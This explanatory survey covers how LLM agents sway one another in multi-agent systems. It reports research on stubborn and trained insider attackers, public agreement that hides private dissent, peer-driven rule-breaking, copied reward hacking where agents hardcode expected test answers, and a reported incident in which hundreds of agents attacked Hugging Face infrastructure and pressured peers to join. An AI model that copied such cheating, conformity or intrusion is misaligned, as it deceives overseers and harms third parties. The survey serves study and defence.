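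Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model in 1990 to allow degrees of stubbornness. Each agent gives weight g to its own first opinion and the rest to the group's current average. In the example where two agents start at 0 and one is fixed at 1, the two settle at (1 − g) / (1 + 2g).

| Weight on an agent's own first opinion | Where the two agents settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
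| 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 25% |

Giving 20 percent of the weight to first opinions prevents a lot of the damage when the fixed member is wrong, but it prevents exactly as much correction when that member is right. Agents that only average opinions can't avoid this trade-off because they can't judge the quality of an argument.

### Stubborn members among real models

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model to language models. One of its theoretical results is that a single member that never updates will win over every fully open-minded agent it can reach, directly or through others. A September press release from the science news service idw, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), compares such a member to a neighbour who keeps insisting that you make noise at night. The neighbour's success depends on how persistent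 they are, how many people they know, and how easily those people change their minds.

To test the theory, the researchers had groups of four, six or eight agents discuss questions for ten rounds. The questions were about common sense or which software tool suits a task. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. One agent in each group had instructions to keep defending a wrong answer. After each round, every agent gave a probability for each option, and the researchers later fitted the equations to these probabilities.

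The fitted equations accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the models' opinions. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, they still accounted for 77 to 97 percent of the variation in the last three. Predicting those last rounds is a fairly easy test, though, because opinions usually settle within ten rounds and settled opinions are easy to predict.

In the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, an attacker's influence depends on the group's layout and the attacker's place in it. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, who can't read one another. Suppose a group has one attacker whose opinion is fixed and five other agents who end up giving equal weight to their own first opinion and to their peers. The attacker's opinion then makes up 58 percent of the group's final average from the centre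 of a star, 31 percent in a fully connected group, and 23 percent from the edge of a star.

In the experiments, the attacker turned 65 percent of the other agents' answers from right to wrong when it was at the centre, 33 percent in a fully connected group, and 24 percent at the edge. These figures cover only questions the group got right without an attacker. They measure something different from the formulas, but the order is as predicted. In many systems, one agent plans the work and passes messages between specialists, so it is at the centre, where a bad agent does the most harm. A shared message board, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, is closer to a fully connected group.

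Real models were far from fully open-minded, since most of them kept their right answers in a fully connected group. Adding honest agents usually protected the group further, though it helped less when the attacker was at the centre. Instructions to be more stubborn and persuasive also protected the group, except on the smallest model. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that stubbornness makes it harder for a group to agree, but they counted only the right answers that agents abandoned, so the results don't show how often stubbornness stops agents from correcting wrong ones.

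Very open groups can also go wrong without an attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much a degree of belief changes when one model puts it into words and another reads it. All four models distorted it. The GPT models, for instance, exaggerated in both directions, while Llama-4-Scout shifted everything down. When the distortion favoured one side, groups that averaged their members' opinions amplified it into a confident consensus, although they should have stayed at 50 percent. Groups whose members kept giving some weight to their first opinions drifted much less.

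### Beliefs relayed through a network

Agents on a social network see only some of the others' posts, and they can pass on what they see. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated this with four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. It used five networks based on real Twitter connections, each with 18 to 42 accounts. In each run, the agents spent ten rounds posting, commenting, reposting and liking in response to one of 55 policy statements. One agent tried to persuade the rest to support the statement, and in half of the 4,400 runs a second agent argued against it. After every round, the researchers estimated each agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 from the probabilities it gave to seven options.

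With one persuader, 53 percent of the GPT-4o agents moved at least 0.1 towards the statement and ended up supporting it. With two opposing persuaders, the average opinion finished close to the one the model gave when asked on its own, though many individual agents swung back and forth along the way. Adding an opponent therefore largely returned the group to the view the model had from training, which helps only if that view is sound. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) points out that the Friedkin–Johnsen model leaves out this pull, because the pull does not depend on the agents' starting opinions.

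A lone persuader had less influence in the densest of the five networks. Only 22 to 52 percent of agents there moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader, compared with 69 to 83 percent in the other four. The averaging model suggests this is because each agent in a dense network hears from many others and so gives the persuader less weight. But only one of the networks was very dense, so something else about it could explain the difference.

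The researchers also recorded whether each post came directly from a persuader or through another agent. When two persuaders competed, agents that saw more of one persuader's posts tended to move towards its side. Over a whole run, direct posts accounted for a shift of about 0.16 to 0.32. Relayed posts had a smaller effect. It was consistent across all four models only for the persuader arguing against the statement, at between 0.015 and 0.053. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, each relayed post from that persuader was associated with about as much movement as a direct one.

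These are correlations, and with a lone persuader the number of posts an agent saw predicted almost nothing. The evidence that beliefs cascade from agent to agent is therefore weaker than the title suggests. There is stronger evidence that such changes are hard to see. Only 0.18 percent of the agents' messages announced a reversal and 12.4 percent a softening, even though the measured opinions often moved substantially. Someone who monitored a group by reading its messages would miss most of these changes. Policy opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the changes were improvements.

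### Honest and hostile members of a mixed group

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a different model might notice what they miss, but it could also mislead them. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities in groups of three agents. Two were copies of Llama-3.1-70B, and the third was another copy, an honest gpt-oss-120b, or a gpt-oss-120b instructed to promote a wrong answer. The next table shows how the honest Llama agents did on hard mathematics problems. The middle columns cover their first chance to revise their answers, and the last column gives their accuracy after five rounds.

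| Third member | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 1% | 11% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 27% | 15% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss | 4% | 40% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer. This was 89 percent when the third member was another Llama, 35 percent when it was an honest gpt-oss and 90 percent when it was a hostile one. The hostile member did far more damage than a third Llama despite the similar shares, because the Llama agents changed their answers more than three times as often with it in the group.

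The choice of measure also affects when it is worth adding an outside model. Nilayam and colleagues use the share of harmful changes, and by their formula, adding an outside model to this group reduces harm on average unless the chance that it is hostile is above about 98 percent. Final accuracy gives a lower threshold. If the outside model is hostile with probability q, expected accuracy is 71(1 − q) + 22q percent. This is above the original 42 percent only if q is below about 59 percent, so the model can be worth adding even when it is somewhat more likely than not to be hostile.

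An honest outsider also helped when another member of the group was hostile. With two honest Llamas and a hostile one, at least one honest member ended up wrong on 31 percent of the problems that both had first solved correctly. That fell to 6 percent when an honest gpt-oss replaced one of the honest Llamas. But the 6 percent figure includes gpt-oss's own answers, and gpt-oss is a newer model built for reasoning. Some of the benefit in both experiments probably came from adding a model that was better at math, so they don't show how much a group would gain from a different model of equal ability.

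### Insiders trained to persuade

The hostile members described so far only followed instructions. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an insider, a model that poses as an ordinary member while working against the group. It joined three copies of Qwen3.5-9B for three rounds of discussion about difficult exam questions. The insider had about 4 billion parameters, less than half as many as each of the other members.

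Without an attack, the honest agents answered 69 percent of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 61 percent with an untrained version of the insider, 43 percent with the most effective method from earlier research, and 25 percent with the trained insider. Persistence alone therefore doesn't explain the trained insider's success. One of the three honest agents had instructions to be suggestible, which made the group easier to mislead, but one such agent can't account for the whole drop.

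The insider was hard to detect. Another model read each discussion and tried to name the hostile member, but it succeeded only 13 percent of the time. When there was no hostile member, it still accused somebody in about 20 percent of discussions.

Three defences that hid suspicious messages from the honest agents raised their accuracy under attack from 25 percent to between 32 and 46 percent. Training the honest agents worked much better, raising it to 69 percent, compared with 71 percent with no attack. Ju and colleagues showed the agents discussions that included an insider and rewarded replies that matched what the same agent had answered without an insider. The trained agents also resisted the strongest earlier attack, which wasn't part of their training.

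The 71 percent is encouraging because it suggests the training didn't harm ordinary discussion. But the insider always argued for a wrong answer, so an agent could have learned to distrust anyone who argues hard for a different view. Neither accuracy figure shows whether a trained agent would still accept a sound argument from a single dissenter. The insider also had no chance to adapt to the defence.

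### Agreement that is not a change of mind

An agent in a group may say it agrees without changing the answer it would give elsewhere. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) tested ten models for this. Two copies of a model discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript or promote an employee. At every turn, each gave a public reply and a confidential one that the other would never see. In some runs, one agent had a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a risk to its career, but no instruction to agree.

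The agent's public and confidential positions differed about 3 percent of the time without this social pressure and about 40 percent of the time with it. The rate under pressure was over 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 60 and 67 percent for GPT-5.4, and about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In some confidential replies, the agent named the pressure as its reason for agreeing in public. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't claim that the confidential reply is what the model really believes, since it too is a response to a prompt. But the difference between the replies does show that some public agreement depends on the audience.

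This matters for a group because the other members see only the public reply and may count it as another independent vote. It also means researchers need several checks to tell a warranted change of mind from conformity. They need to know whether the agent would have changed its answer when reconsidering alone, as Hao and colleagues tested, whether it gives the new answer in private, and whether it responds more to sound arguments than to unsound ones. Nilayam and colleagues' count of changes that ended in a right answer can't distinguish warranted changes from conformity, because the Llama agents may have just copied gpt-oss.

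### What each remedy costs

Collecting independent first answers takes little effort and still lets members correct their mistakes later. It also leaves a record of what each member thought before the discussion. But the groups Choi and colleagues studied answered separately first and still lost accuracy in discussion, so first answers offer little protection if only the final ones count.

Voting on members' first answers protects the group from a persuasive member, who has only one vote, but it also prevents members from correcting each other. Suppose four of five agents reviewing a program think it works, and the fifth has found an input that makes it crash. The group accepts the program by four votes to one. Voting therefore works best on questions where members make unrelated mistakes, and worst when a single member has found something decisive.

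Using different models makes agents less likely to share the same errors, and in Nilayam and colleagues' experiments an honest outsider greatly increased the number of corrections. This remedy sacrifices less useful correction than any other, but the group has to be able to trust the outsider, because a hostile one can use the same openness to do harm.

Weighting members by track record gives the most influence to those that have usually been right. On a question with two options, the answer of an independent member that is right 90 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9. Five independent members that are each right 60 percent of the time have a combined ratio of 1.5^5, or about 7.6, even if they all agree, so the reliable member should outweigh them. But if that member turns hostile, its lies will outweigh them too.

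Abedini and colleagues ran into this problem. They had each agent answer ten warm-up questions with known answers, attached a trust score to each agent's messages, and told the other agents to follow the most trusted members. The table shows how often an attacker made other agents abandon correct answers.

| Model | No trust scores | Trust scores | Trust scores, attacker honest in warm-up | The same, with later checks |
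|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Trust scores worked well until the attacker earned a good one, after which every model was much more vulnerable than it was with no scores. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no scores. The worst case assumed that the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up. Relying on track records also makes the group miss some useful corrections, because it will tend to ignore a newcomer, or a usually unreliable member, that happens to be right.

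A vote can overrule a minority that is right. A group can correct some of these mistakes by letting a minority reopen the question if it offers something the others can check, such as an input that crashes a program. A stubborn or well-trained persuader gains nothing from this rule unless its evidence passes the check. The group will still miss some corrections, because a dissenter may be right without having anything the others can test.

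## What agents do when other agents favour breaking a rule

Agents influence what other agents do as well as what they answer. An agent may break a rule in its instructions after reading other agents' messages without having changed its mind about any fact. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) quotes a message from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The sender acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope of its work, then wrote, "However, task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

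### A forbidden folder

Check Point, the security company where Laurmaa is a research engineer, built an experiment around a similar situation. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. It could obey by reporting that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates, whose messages the researchers had scripted. The researchers tuned the scenario so that the agent would open the folder in roughly half of the runs, which left room for its teammates to sway it either way.

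In some runs, the teammates argued for breaking the rule. In others, they agreed to obey it and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They didn't explain why or ask the agent to do the same.

| What the teammates posted | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Without this influence |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction has been lifted, and several of us have read the file | 11% | 33% |
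| A brief look costs less than three blocked tickets | 9% | 33% |
| I helped you earlier, so please return the favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reverses | 48% | 33% |
| Eight teammates reverse | 98% | 44% |

All three arguments made the agent more obedient. When a teammate told the agent it was choosing the worse option, it replied that the rule was "categorical" and "not a preference or expected-value tradeoff". The reversals made the agent less obedient, and in more than 400 violations it never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason.

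These results come from one model in one scenario. Check Point also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses like this. The two baselines differ by 11 points, which makes the effect of a single reversal uncertain. The effect of eight reversals is far too large for that difference to explain, but an agent that was less undecided at the start might have moved much less.

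The experiment also isn't a clean comparison of arguments with examples, because the teammates who insisted that the restriction had been lifted also said that several of them had read the file. The agent still became more obedient in that case, but the reversals differed in that nobody urged the agent to do anything and the teammates had earlier promised to comply.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

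In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated some of these influences in 17 experiments on programming tasks, most of them with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each problem had one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The rules forbade changing the tests or writing code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer. An agent could instead submit honest code that failed the faulty test, or stop and explain that the test was wrong. Agents that made the faulty test pass were reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

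Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

From the accepted cheat, an agent could learn both that the system tolerated cheating and how to cheat. Both seem to have mattered. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did so when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated. These agents could still see code that passed the test in a rejected cheat. The Check Point agent, by contrast, already knew how to open a folder, so its teammates' example must have influenced it in some other way.

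Explicit encouragement didn't increase cheating. When the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. Vaid didn't find the drop in violations that Check Point found when teammates argued for breaking the rule, but in both studies advocacy spread violations less than example did.

An honest agent's objection had a large effect if it came early enough. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a separate experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the record didn't show whether an earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82 percent did when the cheat was marked as accepted. When the record showed one cheater and no such mark, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

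Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. One scripted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when scripted honest agents posted warnings. Some agents in smaller teams cheated without seeing anyone else cheat. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, while none did when the record was empty.

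Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

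### A peer that offers a justification

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) combined an example of rule-breaking with an excuse for it. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents of the same model and a scripted teammate, on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. In some teams, the scripted teammate announced that it had written the test's expected value into its code and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In others, it said that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained this in its report. In the rest, it stayed silent.

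| Share of agents that cheated | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the overall effect came from DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the teammate's message, because it submitted its code as soon as the tests passed. In 86 percent of runs, its code passed the contradictory test the first time it ran the tests, before the teammate had posted.

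The instructions probably made cheating more likely in every condition. They said that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and they forbade editing the test file but not writing the expected answer into the program. Vaid found that a similar sentence about acceptance could cause cheating by itself. When agents saw no example, 30 of the 68 that read the sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that didn't read it.

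Among agents that cheated, 14 percent described cheating as normal or common practice after the teammate's message, compared with 3 percent when the teammate was silent. For DeepSeek, the figures were 36 and 2 percent. Some agents wrote of "the team norm" or "the team's established practice", although usually only one teammate had said anything. These rates are approximate because the coders agreed only moderately on what counted as describing cheating as normal.

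These agents named their peer as a reason, which the Check Point agent never did. Some of Vaid's agents also cited the fact that a cheat had been accepted in the team record. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning may therefore detect peer influence in some systems but miss it entirely in others.

If agents ignored one another's conduct altogether, they would lose the good influence of honest teammates. The honest teammate's message reduced cheating by 33 points in DeepSeek, a larger change than the cheating teammate produced. It didn't reduce cheating in a smaller set of teams that mixed models from different companies, though those results are only descriptive.

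Agents rarely objected to the cheating teammate directly. Across the 140 teams where it posted, only two agents, both Claude Opus, replied in the chat to urge it to tell its user. The two Claude models told their own users about the teammate's cheating in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports, while the other models did so in 20 percent or fewer. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made no clear difference to how often they reported the cheating.

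### Reasons and requests on the Hugging Face message board

The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote their own messages, and their actions had real victims. According to METR, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the evaluation they were taking was scored. Of the 533 agents active on the message board after the attack accelerated, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

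The agents that joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that helping the board's research into cheating would be broadly useful. They were also generally inclined to help their "peers". They acted out of loyalty to the group as well as for personal advantage, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

A coordinating agent appointed recruiters to request such sacrifices. They looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One recruiter argued that an agent had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its task's answer in a way that would disqualify it, and that the experiment would save hundreds of others. It asked the agent to "please honor commit". Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments.

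Appeals to costs, benefits and obligation had backfired in the Check Point experiment, but there the teammates were asking an agent to abandon a rule it might still have been following. The recruiters were addressing agents that had already joined a project to cheat, and asked them to give up their own chance of success.

Agents on the board had developed signals they could use to object, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but they used them to manage shared infrastructure and avoid disrupting one another's work. When agents questioned in their reasoning whether the attack was permitted, they usually set the concern aside. For example, the agent that took the word "GO" as authorisation had first reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm. Fewer than a tenth of the active agents didn't join the attack quickly, and they didn't necessarily refuse. Some may have been busy with other work or close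 to the end of their runs.

An objection can also fail because nobody can act on it. Vaid mentions a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents doing research reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it spreading.

Many of the agents that found the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so the high rate of joining doesn't show how much of the behaviour the board caused. The incident shows how agents argued with and recruited one another, but only a controlled experiment could show what they would have done alone. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

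### Rank, managers and conditional help

Agents may be more likely to comply with an improper request when it comes from a superior. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested six models in paired roles such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One character made a request that the other should have refused. GPT-5 complied with 7.4 percent of requests from the higher-ranking character and 5.2 percent from the lower-ranking one. The gap was between 2 and 4 percentage points in all six models.

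That effect is small and hard to measure. A model judged compliance, and human annotators agreed with it in only about 80 percent of cases, although its mistakes would create a gap only if they favoured one side. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether rank would persuade an agent to do something seriously harmful.

When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show none of this bias, its compliance with harmful requests fell to 0.3 percent or less, whoever asked. But the same kind of instruction also removed nearly all of GPT-5's openness to persuasion in ordinary discussions, where its partners' success rate fell from 16–18 percent to below 2 percent, whatever their rank.

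Ability may influence deference more than assigned status does. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the weaker of two models deferred in 78 percent of trials, regardless of which model had the higher status. The stronger model deferred in only 37 percent of trials when it also had the higher status. The trials did not measure rule-breaking.

A manager's demand can have a much larger effect than rank in a role-play. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant. The law required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Demands from managers greatly reduced compliance with the law, as did information about whether other agents had been fined or had escaped an audit.

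Stating a weak penalty could also reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the prompt stated only the requirement, but obeyed just 34 percent of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine equalled the price difference between the cheapest supplier and the cheapest certified one, so breaking the law would save money on average. Other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, still obeyed every time.

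The Check Point agent rejected a similar calculation when a teammate argued for it. The models and rules differ, so we can't be sure why, but an agent may resist a cost-benefit argument from someone trying to persuade it and still make the same calculation when the figures appear as background information. In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the models in Okamoto and colleagues' study mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning, so they hadn't overlooked it.

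Other agents can also make refusal harder by withholding help. In an experiment that the AI Alignment Foundation described in November 2026, agents disclosed a secret in 2 percent of runs on an ordinary help board and in 15 percent when other agents made their help conditional. The Check Point teammate that asked for a favour in return had already given its help, so the agent lost nothing by saying no. An agent that still needs help loses it by refusing, and citing a principle won't get its task done.

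### What the resistance consists in

The Check Point agent broke the rule in almost every run when eight teammates broke it first. An evaluator who tested it only with arguments would wrongly conclude that bad teammates made it safer.

The agent's explanation for its resistance, that it treated the rule as categorical, also fits poorly with its behaviour, since it opened the folder in a third of runs when nobody urged it to. More plausibly, urging the agent to break a rule draws its attention to the rule and makes the message look like the kind of manipulation that models learn to refuse. A teammate's report that it has opened a file contains no request for the agent to refuse.

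Researchers could test this by adding to the reversal messages a one-sentence request that the agent open the folder too. If violations fell, the agent would be responding to the attempt to persuade it. Researchers could also have teammates first open the folder and then decide to obey. An agent that simply follows changes in the group's behaviour should then obey more often.

An agent might reasonably infer from eight reversals by its teammates that the restriction could no longer apply, at least if the teammates weren't just copying one another. But this doesn't explain the experiment's results very well, because the agent became more obedient when its teammates said outright that the restriction had been lifted.

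The Claude models showed a different kind of resistance, since they resisted even when nobody urged them to cheat and told the user that the test was wrong instead. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. Over 90 percent of the Claude agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment read the teammate's message, and none of them cheated.

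Even so, a model with a perfect record in a small test may still cheat sometimes. A model that cheated in 3.5 percent of runs would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 84 runs without cheating. At that rate, about 25 of 700 agents would cheat, and other agents might copy their work. The result also may not hold for related models or in other settings. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents built on small open-weight models could induce stronger commercial models to cheat. Vaid notes that in those experiments Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

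An agent that ignored every teammate would avoid bad examples but miss the warnings and honest examples that reduced cheating. Vaid told agents that the team record described what others had done and was for information only. GPT-4.1 still copied the accepted cheat in 80 percent of runs, down from 86 percent. Adding a note beside the cheat that the test was faulty reduced copying to 44 percent. Unlike the first message, which only told the agent how to regard its teammates, the note gave it a fact about the task that it could check against the specification.

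## Whether to hold firm against an argument one cannot refute

Sometimes an agent finds no fault in an argument and still has good reason to distrust its conclusion. For instance, a teammate might argue that a rule against opening a folder no longer serves any purpose. Blogger Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on Slate Star Codex) argues that most people are usually right to reject the conclusion of an argument that looks sound to them, though doing so seems irrational.

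### Convincing arguments for false conclusions

When young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it so persuasive that he saw little point in looking for rebuttals. He then found the rebuttals just as persuasive, and the replies to the rebuttals too. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. Alexander decided to stop judging arguments about ancient history and accept what professors of archaeology believe. He uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for this refusal to evaluate arguments in a field where you know your evaluation is unreliable.

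The reasoning for holding firm is that convincing arguments exist for false conclusions as well as true ones, and the listener can't tell which kind they are hearing. On this view, being convinced is weak evidence, or none, that the conclusion is true, so the listener should keep their earlier opinion.

The first step holds because if four theories exclude one another, at least three are false, so at least three-quarters of such arguments lead to false conclusions. Language models also encounter convincing falsehoods, as Ni's experiment with false rationales showed.

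The second step depends on the listener and the subject. The model in Ni's experiment accepted right suggestions much more often than wrong ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Alexander distrusts their own reason mainly with "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". The step is most plausible when the listener can't test anything and the speaker has had years to refine the argument.

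The conclusion also assumes that false claims come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do. This holds for the skilled advocate that can argue equally well for either side, and it may well hold for crank history. But if, in some field, nine in ten true claims have a convincing argument and only one in ten false claims do, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 9, even for a listener who can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

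Even then, the listener has no reason to become more certain. Alexander describes refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility that you might be right", but his Bayesian justification supports only keeping the prior. Someone who gave Velikovsky a 2 percent chance of being right before reading the book should still give him 2 percent afterwards.

The prior also needs a source, and Alexander takes his from archaeologists, who do evaluate arguments. In another of the essay's examples, doctors ignore exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and wait for specialist institutes to evaluate them. The policy works for one person because others don't follow it. Alexander concedes this, and says that people who never develop the habit are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. If every agent in a group deferred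 to the others, none would evaluate the arguments.

### Clarity as a reason to stop checking

Alexander found out that Velikovsky's book was unreliable only by reading further. *The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) explains why a listener might not get that far. People treat the feeling of clarity that comes with understanding something as a signal that they have looked into it enough. A manipulator who makes a set of beliefs feel clearer than it should can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they notice its flaws. Alexander knew not to trust their own judgement about ancient history, but someone manipulated in this way may not know to distrust theirs, because they would be relying on a feeling of clarity that the manipulator has faked.

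Stopping early can do a lot of damage even if the flaw is no harder to find than usual. If each check has an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the flaw, a listener who makes four checks will miss it about 6 percent of the time. One who stops after the first check, because everything seems to make sense, will miss it 50 percent of the time.

Language models also have to stop checking at some point, whether or not they feel anything. Batra and colleagues' forced-answer test suggests that they often settle on a new answer before writing any reasoning. An agent would be safer if it decided how much to check based on how bad a mistake would be and what the sender stands to gain, rather than on how neatly the argument fits together. Clarity isn't a bad sign in itself, since correct proofs can also be very clear.

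### Ignoring evidence because one knows the answer

A listener can also hold firm for a bad reason. The philosopher Saul Kripke described one in a 1972 lecture at Cambridge. Gilbert Harman discussed a version in print in 1973, and Kripke published his own only in 2011, according to Borges. Applied to an agent that reviews code, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The reviewer knows that a security hole is closed.
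2. Any evidence that the hole is open therefore points to something false, so it is misleading.
3. The reviewer should disregard evidence that it knows to be misleading.
4. So the reviewer should disregard all future evidence that the hole is open.

Now suppose another agent produces a log of an attacker getting in through the hole. Ignoring the log would be absurd, yet each step in the argument for ignoring it looks reasonable. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The reviewer may know today that the hole is closed, but after seeing the log it no longer knows this and so can't dismiss the log as misleading. Another answer is that the reviewer can only act on what it thinks it knows, and it is sometimes wrong about that.

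Kripke was also concerned with decisions made in advance. While the reviewer still knows that the hole is closed, it could resolve never to look at contrary evidence, and then no log could undermine its knowledge. This would be harmless if the reviewer could be certain. But it may be only 99 percent sure. If the log is a hundred times more likely to exist when the hole is open, reading it should lower the reviewer's confidence to about 50 percent, and a reviewer that had resolved not to look would miss that evidence.

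Alexander's policy is to dismiss a kind of argument that the listener can't judge, whichever side it supports, whereas a dogmatist dismisses evidence because it supports the wrong side. An agent can test which it is doing by asking whether it would also dismiss an equally clever argument for its present opinion. If it would welcome that argument, it is being dogmatic. The reviewer also can't use Alexander's policy to justify ignoring the log, because the reviewer can check the log by repeating the attack.

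### Disagreement between equals

Sometimes another agent that is just as capable and has nothing to gain still disagrees. Philosophers call such an agent an epistemic peer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, which he calls the equal weight view. David Christensen has defended a similar position. Suppose two agents are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they disagree, one of them must be right, but neither is more likely to be, so each should put its own chance of being right at 50 percent.

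Elga thinks denying this leads to an absurdity. Suppose the two agents disagree on ten questions, and one sides with itself every time because the answers are its own. Without checking any answers, it could then count ten cases in which it was right and its partner was wrong, and conclude that it is the better judge. Elga also extends the view to advisers who are better or worse than the listener. If the errors are independent and the partner is right 90 percent of the time, the first agent's chance of being right when they disagree drops to 31 percent.

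Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that splitting the difference takes account of people's opinions but ignores how well the evidence supports them. Suppose the evidence supports 20 percent confidence in a claim. One agent reads it correctly and says 20 percent, while its peer misreads it and says 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50, even though the first agent was right. If both misread the evidence and say 80, they stay at 80, and the rule treats their shared belief as reasonable. On Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, the agents should weigh the original evidence as well as each other's opinions.

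The trouble with Kelly's advice is that the agent that misread the evidence also thinks it read it correctly. Two agents can often avoid this problem by treating both answers as possibly right, finding the step where their reasoning diverges, and checking that step with a new method. If they disagree about what a program does, for example, they could run it. If they can only repeat the reasoning that led them to disagree, Elga's advice is safer.

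Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who applies it universally would have to become less confident in it when their peers disagree with it. This problem matters less to an agent that only wants a rule for comparing forecasts or code reviews.

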